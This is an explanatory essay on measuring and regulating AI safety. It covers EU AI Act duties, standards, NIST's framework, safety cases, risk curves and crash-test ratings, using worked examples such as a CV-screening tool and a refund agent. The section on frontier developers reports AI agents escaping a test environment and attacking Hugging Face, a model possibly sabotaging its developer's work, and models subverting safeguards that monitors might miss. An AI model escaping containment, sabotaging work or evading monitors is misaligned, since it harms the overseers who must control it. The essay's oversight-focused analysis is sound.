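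Even the three figures together would not show whom the tool wrongly rejects. Suppose 80 of the suitable applicants are women and 120 are men, and the tool wrongly rejects 40 of the women and 10 of the men. It then rejects 50% of suitable women and about 8% of suitable men. If it had wrongly rejected 20 women and 30 men, the rate would have been 25% for both, and none of the three figures would have changed. The test also treats the recruiters' past decisions as the correct answers. If the recruiters tended to undervalue women, the tool scores better by doing the same.

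### The same tool under Article 9

Article 9 requires the company to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination. It must estimate those risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, such as an employer treating the tool's suggestions as final and never opening a rejected application. It must then take measures against the risks and keep reviewing the risks using data collected after the tool goes on sale.

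The company must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, for example by retraining the tool. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider how much employers are likely to know. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

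Testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the tool's purpose. Suppose the company decides in advance that the tool may wrongly reject no more than 10% of suitable women and 10% of suitable men. The first version fails, but after retraining, the tool wrongly rejects 6 of the 80 women and 9 of the 120 men, or 7.5% of each.

Whether this passes depends on what "probabilistic" means, which the article does not explain. If the limit applies to the observed rate, 7.5% passes. But a tool with a true rate of 10% would wrongly reject six or fewer of 80 suitable women about 30% of the time. If the company had required 95% confidence that the true rate was below 10%, the tool could have wrongly rejected at most three of the 80 women.

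An inspector can check whether the company wrote down its threshold before the test and whether the tool met it, but can't look up in the Act whether the threshold should have been 10%, 5% or 20%.

Finally, the measures must leave a risk, from each hazard and overall, that "is judged to be acceptable". If an employer receives 20,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from suitable people, then at 7.5% the tool would wrongly reject 150 suitable people a year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many of them recruiters would have overlooked without the tool, and partly on how bad it is to lose a chance at a job.

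| Duty | What an inspector can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Declare accuracy (Article 15) | Whether the figure is in the instructions and a repeat test confirms it | Whether the metric suits the tool |
| Reach an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15) | Whether the tool performs as declared | How much accuracy is enough |
| Test against thresholds set beforehand (Article 9) | Whether the company set them in time and the tool met them | Whether they are strict enough |
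| Reduce risk to an acceptable level (Article 9) | Whether the company followed and documented the steps | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes guiding the last of these judgements with established principles, including ALARP, which requires a company to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. The company must keep reducing a risk until the next step would take far more money or effort than the improvement justifies. If the tool still passes one unsuitable applicant in 12, it will reject about 16,650 of the 20,000 applications. A recruiter who spent a minute on each rejected application would need about 280 hours a year, or less than two hours for each of the 150 suitable people the tool had missed. That seems a modest amount of time, so the company would have trouble claiming that it had done everything practicable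 if it didn't at least recommend such a check. Inspectors can use ALARP to ask whether a company has done enough, but two reasonable inspectors could still disagree about the answer.

### The standards and the new dates

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. A *harmonised* standard is one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, regulators presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023. It renewed the request in June 2025 with a deadline about ten weeks away, and they missed that deadline.

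That October, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final formal vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft went well. In that case, they will deal with any comments from the consultation in the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Providers may therefore follow a first edition before its drafters have answered some of the objections to it.

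EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear, in July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider organises and documents its work, so it includes no pass-or-fail test of a CV-screening tool itself.

The risk management standard is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC finished one version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). They put a version dated May 2026, *AI Risk Management* (2026), out for consultation. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If they adopt it in this form, the company selling the CV-screening tool would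 still choose its own limit.

The standards for accuracy and robustness seem to be further behind. CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover both in one standard. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, work on separate standards for each began on 4 August 2026. The drafters can presumably reuse material from the joint project, which DIN dates to May 2025. Even so, the duty that is easiest to check has one of the least developed standards, perhaps because declaring a figure is easier than agreeing on a method that suits every kind of system.

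The delays helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the duties themselves. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

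### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with five others, such as privacy and fairness. It defines reliability much as engineers do, and a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics, which is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that a valid and reliable system must also have the others.

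NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far their results apply outside the conditions in which they developed it. They should also evaluate the system's safety regularly, and show that the remaining risk is within their own tolerance and that the system can fail safely. The safety metrics NIST suggests cover reliability, robustness, monitoring and the speed of response to failures. None of these metrics counts harm, and NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

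NIST is more open than the Act about what is hard to measure. It says that experts have not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. It also says that a human baseline for comparison is hard to find, and Bean and colleagues needed a control group to get one. Organisations should therefore record which risks they cannot or will not measure. For the maker of the CV-screening tool, an important one would be the risk of rejecting good applicants. Data from use can reveal bad hires, but employers never find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

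NIST added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. These changes would not affect how NIST separates reliability from safety. NIST expects to hold a formal review by 2028.

### Process or threshold?

There are good reasons to regulate safety through a process. The Act covers hiring tools, medical devices and systems that help run power grids, and no single failure rate would suit all of them. The right limit also depends on what happens after a failure. A 7.5% rate of wrongful rejection is less serious if a recruiter rereads the rejected applications, and a law that limited only the tool's error rate would give the company no credit for that review. A process can also address hazards that nobody foresaw.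 A legal limit on crashes would not have applied to Waymo's cars passing school buses, but a provider that must review data from use has to consider reports of such incidents.

The objection is that, without thresholds, much of this becomes paperwork. The provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk, chooses the metrics, runs the tests and, for hiring tools, assesses its own compliance. One company could allow its tool to wrongly reject 5% of suitable applicants and a competitor could allow 30%, and both could produce a complete file. An inspector who thought 30% was too high would have no set figure to cite. Checklists make this worse. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns that article of the Act into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A provider can answer yes whether the error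 rate is 1% or 40%. Checklists can also be filled in falsely, as at Texas City, where staff often ticked off steps they had not completed.

Regulators can set a figure for risk and also require a process, as the FAA does in aviation. It sets a maximum failure rate of one in a billion and ties that rate to a level of severity. It also requires a development process, because testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low. The FAA can set such a figure because it regulates one industry, in which everyone agrees that losing an aircraft is catastrophic.

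Hiring could have thresholds too. American regulators adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, they generally treat this as evidence of discrimination. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the company's test were 800 women and 1,200 men, and the first version of its tool passed 80 of the women and 220 of the men. The rates are 10% and 18.3%, a ratio of 0.55, so the tool would fail. The rule is crude, since a tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass, but it gives inspectors a threshold that the company did not choose.

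The Act leaves room for limits like this. In its request, the Commission allows sector-specific standards and asks for metrics and "suitably defined levels" of accuracy for certain systems where justified. Deciding who should set the limits is harder. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), which discusses the Commission's original proposal, argues that judgements about acceptable risk need detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. For a CV-screening tool, that would mean consulting job applicants before deciding how many suitable applicants the tool may reject.

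## Safety cases: an argument in place of a score

The EU AI Act lets the maker of a CV-screening tool set its own limit on wrongful rejections, so the company has to persuade others that the limit is strict enough and that the tool meets it. Companies in several dangerous industries set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need one before they can go into service.

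Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. After Piper Alpha, the official inquiry recommended that offshore operators write safety cases as well as follow fixed rules. Wilkinson, who regulated the North Sea industry in the 1990s, says in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that platforms differed too much, and technology changed too fast, for anyone to write a rule for everything. The operator therefore decides what to argue, and the regulator challenges it. AI products are more like these platforms than like the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which suit detailed rules because one organisation runs a few similar designs.

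### The parts of the argument

Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The engineer first has to specify which pump, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means. She then splits the claim into smaller ones, one for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. She keeps splitting until she can support each claim directly with evidence, and records any assumptions along the way.

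Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument explains how the design controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as the quality of a test. The operational argument covers what users and staff must keep doing once the system is in service. When engineers mix them, readers struggle to find the part about risk.

### A safety case for a triage assistant

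Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to read a nurse's notes on each patient who arrives in its emergency department and suggest "urgent" or "routine". The nurse makes the decision. On 10,000 past patients, the assistant was 92% accurate. Of the 1,000 urgent patients, it marked 40 as routine.

The main claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for sorting adult walk-in patients in this department. The hospital defines that as leaving no more than 15 urgent patients a year in the routine queue, which is how many it leaves there now. For this hazard, it needs the following claims:

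| Claim | Evidence | Number or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant marks about 4% of urgent patients as routine | 40 of 1,000 in the test | Number |
| Future patients will resemble those in the test | Comparison of ages, symptoms and seasons | Some of each |
| Nurses correct three in four of these errors | 30 of 40 in a trial with nurses | Number |
| Checks on waiting patients find four in five of the rest | Hospital audit | Number |
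| Nurses will keep checking as they get used to the assistant | Regular audits after launch | Judgement at first |
| A limit of 15 a year is strict enough | Discussion with doctors and patients | Judgement |

If the department sees 5,000 urgent patients a year, the expected number left in the routine queue is

5,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 10

This is below the limit. But if nurses corrected 30 of 40 errors in a trial, their true correction rate could still be only 60%, and then the answer would be 16. The hospital would therefore do better to run a larger trial with nurses than to try to raise accuracy by another percentage point, since that gain might come entirely from routine patients.

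The accuracy figure also hides a second hazard. The assistant made 800 errors, so it must have marked 760 routine patients as urgent. If nurses accepted every suggestion, the urgent queue would be 72% longer than it should be, and urgent patients would wait behind routine ones. The hospital needs separate claims about this hazard.

Critics can attack a safety case in two ways. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false, such as a pilot in which 20 urgent patients were left waiting. An *undercutting* challenge shows that the evidence does not adequately support the claim. For example, if all the test patients came in summer, the 4% figure might still be right in winter, but the test would not be a good reason to believe it.

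### UL 4600 and the Liverpool framework

Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that calls for companies to keep an up-to-date safety case. The National Academies describe the safety case as covering design decisions, risk assessments, tests and measures to reduce risk, with evidence and reasoning for each claim. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, but it does call for companies to track indicators of whether their claims still hold. If a robotaxi company claimed that its cars stay stopped while a school bus has its stop sign out, every illegal pass would count against the claim, even if no one was hurt.

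A company may also need to know how good one machine-learning component has to be for the whole vehicle to be safe. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Huang and colleagues, offers a method for working this out. The group, based mainly at the University of Liverpool, developed it partly on underwater robots. A team of experts first looks for hazards by asking what would happen if the system did too much, too little or nothing. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to each accident. Finally, they choose a target for the whole system, often by comparison with human performance, and work back from it to a limit for each component.

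Suppose a driverless shuttle is allowed to run no more than one red light in a million. It runs a red light only if its camera model misreads the light and a radio signal from the junction also fails. The radio signal fails once in 1,000 times. If the two failures are independent, the shuttle stays within its limit as long as the model misreads no more than one red light in 1,000.

To check whether the model meets such a limit, Dong and colleagues use its *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs expected in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells of similar ones and calculate

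λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell, and λ is the overall probability of misclassification. They estimate λᵢ by trying random inputs from the cell, which is a test of robustness. They count robustness only when the model's answer is correct, because a model that labels every image a dog would otherwise count as perfectly robust.

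With just three large cells, the shuttle's model might misread 0.01% of red lights by day, 0.05% at night and 3% in low sun. If these conditions make up 80%, 18% and 2% of its route, then

λ = 0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.18 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.00077

The model passes. On a route with low sun 5% of the time and correspondingly less ordinary daylight, λ would be about 0.0017, and the same model would fail. A test set with equal numbers of images from each condition would give an error rate of about 1%, which is wrong for both routes.

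Dong and colleagues list several assumptions that the method depends on. One is that the available data reflect real use, which they acknowledge may be false because developers often balance their training data across categories. Another is that the model's most common answer is correct in cells with no data, so a model will look perfect in any such cell where it is consistently wrong.

Zhao (2025), who himself worked on the Liverpool framework, says in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that nobody yet has a rigorous method for turning a model's robustness into a claim about a whole system. The framework is also designed for classifiers. It could suit the triage assistant, which chooses between two labels, but a chatbot's answers have no fixed list of labels to check against.

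### How far frontier AI developers have gone

Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are at an early stage. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about them "nascent". In 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere drafted a template for one of the simplest kinds, which argues that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The main evidence is low scores on hacking tests, so the developer also has to show that the testers drew out the model's full abilities.

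Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve a similar purpose. In a 2025 pilot report, it argued that the risk of one of its models sabotaging the company's work was very low but not negligible. It did not attach a probability to that judgement.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The failure was in the test setup, not in a model score. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

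According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team writes a dissent report looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review it, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or release.

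Some claims in a safety case can include measurements, such as how quickly staff answer alerts or what share of known misbehaviour the monitors catch. People have to judge whether all the protections together are good enough for a particular model.

Four outside organisations agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims listed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, strong tests do not provoke them to do so, models have not tried to do so during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The third claim depends on the fourth because monitors may miss attempts. If they caught only half of all attempts and there had been three, there would be a one in eight chance that they missed all three.

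Outsiders have already found problems with OpenAI's containment. The company resumed frontier training on 1 October, after cutting the training off from the internet. Singh writes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. OpenAI can fix weaknesses that outsiders report, but they need access to find them. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but said their access fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

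### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, writes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

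Her main example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review of the accident, explains in *Zen and Safety Cases* that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

BAE Systems, which made the Nimrod, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because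 it had flown successfully for 30 years. But by the rule of three, even 30 years without a fire of this kind would be compatible with a rate of one every ten years.

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod as evidence that safety cases can encourage paperwork at the expense of real safety. Haddon-Cave instead thought a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft, and he recommended better ones. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, home-grown and easy to understand. In his *Nimrod Review* statement of December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

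These readings are compatible, because a good safety case might have revealed the danger that the bad one gave everyone a reason to stop looking for. Much therefore depends on who challenges the case. Hawkins wants engineers to look for rebuttals at every step, before they commit to a design, and then to get an independent review. Wilkinson puts more weight on a strong regulator. OpenAI's dissent reports follow the same principle, but their writers work for the company whose training run the reports may delay. An independent adviser wasn't enough to make the Nimrod's safety case a good one.

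### Cost and evidence

A safety case also takes money and time from other safety work. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of the British offshore regime in which some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. In one or two instances, the cost reportedly threatened to make operations uneconomic. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. The delay may be justified for a frontier model, but a hospital that spent £400,000 on a safety case for its triage assistant might have saved more patients by hiring nurses. Haddon-Cave argued that the work should be in proportion to the risk.

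No one knows whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support her claim. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the British safety-case regime began, so they can't show what changed when it was introduced. He also helped develop that regime and designed much of the Australian one.

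The 2003 review found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. The review's evidence on safety culture was mixed, though generally positive. These findings make it plausible that safety cases reduced accidents, but they rest mostly on what people in the industry thought.

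Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed, and they call the overall evidence for safety cases "poor". They point out that most other safety activities have the same problem, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, such as detailed standards for each industry. Answering it from accident counts will take a long time because major disasters are rare.

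### Comparing two safety cases

A buyer can rank two models by accuracy in seconds, but two safety cases may cover different settings, hazards and limits. The hospital can make them comparable by setting all three itself and asking each supplier to argue for the same claim. Suppose one assistant misses 4% of urgent patients and nurses correct 75% of those errors, so 1% of urgent patients are still missed. A rival misses 3%, but its explanations are so persuasive that nurses correct 60% of its errors, so 1.2% are still missed. The first assistant is safer even though it is less accurate. This approach doesn't help compare a triage assistant with a frontier model, but it is hard to see what decision would require that.

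Some researchers have tried to attach a level of confidence to the argument. This is easiest for a single numerical claim. Dong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability of a misclassification, which at 95% confidence is

E(λ) + 1.645√V(λ)

where E(λ) is the estimate and V(λ) is its variance. The shuttle's estimate of 0.00077 passes the limit of 0.001 if its standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.0001, because the upper limit is then about 0.0009. If the standard error is twice as large, the upper limit is 0.0011 and the model fails.

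Confidence in a whole argument is much harder to calculate. Researchers have been trying since the 1990s, often with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of claims linked by probabilities. Suppose a safety case needs five claims to be true and an engineer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Some of the 95% figures would be guesses, such as the one for whether nurses will still be checking carefully in a year. The calculation also includes only the hazards listed in the safety case, so for the Nimrod it would have left out the same dangers the engineers missed.

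## What a usable safety measure would need

The usual way to express a system's risk as one number is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. The total is the *expected loss*, the average loss over a very large number of uses. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, expresses it in euros per year when the losses are in money. But two systems with the same expected loss can call for very different decisions.

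Suppose system A loses €10 once in 100 uses, and system B loses €1 million once in 10 million uses. Both lose €0.10 per use on average. A shop that uses one of them 100,000 times a year can expect the following:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| What usually happens | A total between €9,400 and €10,600 | No loss in 99 years out of 100 |
| Cost of a bad year | Slightly more than usual | €1 million |
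| Test uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing a loss | 300 | 30 million |

The shop can cover A's losses from its ordinary budget, but it would need insurance or large reserves for B, which could bankrupt it. A trial of a few hundred uses would probably reveal A's fault but almost certainly miss B's. Limiting each payment to €500 would remove nearly all of B's expected loss but none of A's.

The difference matters less to a company with 10 billion uses a year. B would cause it about 1,000 losses a year, and its total losses would be close to €1 billion with either system. Even then, the average is a fair summary only if B's losses happen independently, rather than all at once because of one bad update.

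### Risk as a list and a curve

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible scenario s has a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk R is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) consider it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer "probability and consequence".

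To draw the list as a curve, an analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The height of the curve at x is the probability of losing x or more. A's curve is at 1 in 100 for losses up to €10, then drops to zero. B's is at 1 in 10 million for losses up to €1 million. A is riskier for small losses and B for large ones, so neither is simply the riskier system. An analyst can still rank them by deciding how much worse it is to lose €1 million than €10, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that reducing a curve to one number loses a great deal of information.

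The analyst is also unsure where the curve lies, so Kaplan and Garrick draw several, each with a level of confidence. If the 90% curve is at 1 in 1,000 for losses of €5,000 or more, the analyst is 90% confident that such losses happen no more often than that.

### What the measure has to include

A safety measure has to start with a list of losses and hazards, because testers can count only the ones someone has named. It also has to state the system boundary and the setting. As Leveson points out in *Safety-III*, a gun fires as reliably in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but it is more dangerous in the mall.

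A usable safety measure also needs a record of exposure, meaning how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues point out that AI incident reports rarely include this, so nobody can turn the number of incidents into a rate. They suggest public registries that record how many copies of a system are in use, how many hours it has run, or how many tool calls it has made.

A severity scale needs ratios that someone is prepared to defend. If a violation rated 4 counts four times as much as one rated 1, the people using the scale should be willing to accept four of the milder violations to avoid one of the more severe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 14 of the 36 that grade severity give a principled reason for their grades. When losses are of different kinds, such as deaths and damaged property,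 Kaplan and Garrick allow the analyst to keep them separate. The retailer could likewise set one limit for money and another for leaks of personal data, without putting a dollar value on a leak.

An estimate also needs an upper bound, or a developer could get a perfect score by testing very little. After ten test requests without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%.

The bound covers only the kinds of situation in the test, so the measure also has to include a statement of what the testers left out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do this explicitly, according to Yu and colleagues. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic of a famous nuclear reactor safety study who said he worried about scenarios nobody had thought of. They reply that any alternative to nuclear power has unlisted scenarios too. They also propose adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability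 from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This works best after long experience, and even then the estimate doesn't show how much harm a surprise would do.

Once the system is in use, its operator should compare the predictions with real incidents. If a retailer's test predicts 1,000 wrong payments a year and an audit finds 3,000, the test probably didn't resemble real requests.

The operator also needs a decision rule before seeing the results, because a bad result is easy to excuse once a launch date is close. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation. People accept a risk for the benefits that come with it, and should refuse it if they could get the same benefits more safely at little extra cost. A sensible limit for the refund agent therefore depends on how much the retailer's staff would wrongly pay out doing the same work.

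The last two requirements concern repeated use. The test must be hard to game, for example because it uses new requests each time, and it must be cheap enough to run for every release. A retailer that gets a new version of its agent every month but can afford only one evaluation a year will have no safety evidence for 11 of the 12 versions.

### A one-page profile of the refund agent

The tables below show what such a measure could look like for the retailer's refund agent. **All the figures are invented.**

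| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The model, its instructions, the order database, the payment tool, and the clerk who checks refunds above $500 |
| Setting | One online shop with English-speaking customers |
| Exposure | 100,000 requests a year, 1,000 of them above $500; about 50 attempts a year to get another customer's data |
| Tests | 6,000 recent requests up to $500 and 600 above it; 100 wrong refunds slipped into the clerk's queue; 1,000 attempts to get another customer's data |
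| Not tested | Other languages, the Christmas rush, forged photographs, tricks nobody has thought of |
| Check after launch | Staff review 200 randomly chosen decisions a month |
| Protection against gaming | New test requests for every release, hidden from the developers |
| Cost | $3,000 and four days per release |

| Loss | Estimate per year | 95% upper bound | Limit set before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
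| Wrong payments up to $500 (average $20) | $19,800 | $24,600 | $35,000 together with the next row |
| Wrong payments above $500 that the clerk approves (average $2,000) | $2,000 | $6,500 | See above |
| Customers wrongly refused a refund | 1,980 | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| Leaks of another customer's data | None seen in the test | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Largest plausible loss from a single trick | Not a yearly figure | $124,000 | $25,000 |

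The first row comes from 60 wrong payments in the 6,000 smaller requests, or 1%. The shop gets 99,000 such requests a year, so it can expect 990 wrong payments of about $20. In the second row, the agent wrongly approved 12 of the 600 larger requests (2%), and the clerk approved five of the 100 wrong refunds in her queue (5%). That gives

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $2,000

The upper bounds for those two rates are 3.2% and 10.2%. Multiplying them gives a cautious figure of about $6,500.

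The limits for payments and refusals match the performance of the retailer's staff before it had an agent. The agent also wrongly refused 120 of the smaller requests, so its accuracy on those requests is 97%. The profile doesn't include that figure because no limit depends on it.

The last row asks what would happen if a customer found a wording that made the agent pay for nothing. If thieves started using it at 6 p.m. on a Friday and collected five refunds of $400 an hour until staff returned at 8 a.m. on Monday, the shop would lose

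62 × 5 × $400 = $124,000

The agent meets every limit except this one, so the retailer can't release it under its own rule. The retailer could keep using its staff, pay for a better model or limit the damage. The cheapest option is to make the payment system stop the agent when its unchecked refunds reach $6,000 in a day, slightly more than twice the usual total. The weekend includes parts of four calendar days, so the thieves could take at most $24,000. Once engineers have checked that the cap works, the retailer can release the agent.

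If the retailer had used only expected loss, its decision would have depended on a guess about how often such a trick would succeed. If it guessed once in 50 years, the trick would add about $2,500 a year to the upper bound of $31,100 for wrong payments, and the agent would pass without a cap. If it guessed once in 20 years, the trick would add $6,200 a year and the agent would fail. Nobody at the shop could say which guess was better, but with the cap the agent passes on either one.

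### Crash-test stars

Buyers use some simple safety ratings. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crashes new cars under published rules and awards them up to five stars. Taking part is voluntary, according to the European road-safety group ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). The stars are easy to use because they help with one decision, which car to buy. Manufacturers don't award the stars themselves. Because every car goes through the same crashes, the testers don't need to know how far anyone will drive.

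Euro NCAP combines its results into one star rating but limits how much a strong result can offset a weak one. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* explains that, under the previous scheme, a car needed minimum scores in all four areas to earn five stars. Euro NCAP now gives each of four stages, from safe driving to what happens after a crash, a score out of 100, and still sets a minimum for each. Under a rule that Euro NCAP (2026) set out in July, a car that would otherwise earn five stars can get no more than four if any body region is rated red. A rating for refund agents could similarly deny the top grade to any agent that leaked personal data in the test.

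Data from real crashes suggest that Euro NCAP stars predict serious harm. In collisions between cars, those with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating, according to Tingvall (2002). *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005) found that each extra star reduced the risk of a severe or fatal injury by 12% and the risk of death or long-term disability by 7%. At least one other analysis found no significant relationship between Euro NCAP scores and deaths or severe injuries, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

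The stars did not predict the risk of any injury, partly because they did not reflect minor neck injuries. Tingvall also warned that the link might be weaker for individual car models. Cars also get a separate score for protecting pedestrians. *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP* found less permanent impairment among pedestrians hit by cars with better scores, but only where the speed limit was 50 km/h or lower.

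These studies show that higher-rated cars tend to protect people better, but not that the ratings led manufacturers to improve their cars. Better evidence on whether ratings have that effect comes from the United States. In 2012, IIHS introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

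IIHS later crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating, while three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side test had. Both sides of a car have the same manufacturer, model year and price, so the difference is strong evidence that the driver-side test had changed the design, and that some manufacturers had improved only what it measured. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant they could improve more vehicles quickly.

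IIHS responded that it might rate the passenger's side too. By the following year, many of the cars it tested had better passenger airbags, apparently designed with that test in mind (IIHS (2017)). Euro NCAP has also had to change its tests. It told Auto Express that there was "a formula to get five stars" and that everyone knew it. Since 2026, it has reserved the right to vary its tests of driver-assistance systems, and it checks on real roads whether cars show the correct speed limit. The first two cars rated under the new rules, from BMW and Zeekr, both got five stars (Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026)). The manufacturers may have prepared well, but two top scores can't show whether the new rating separates safer cars from more dangerous ones.

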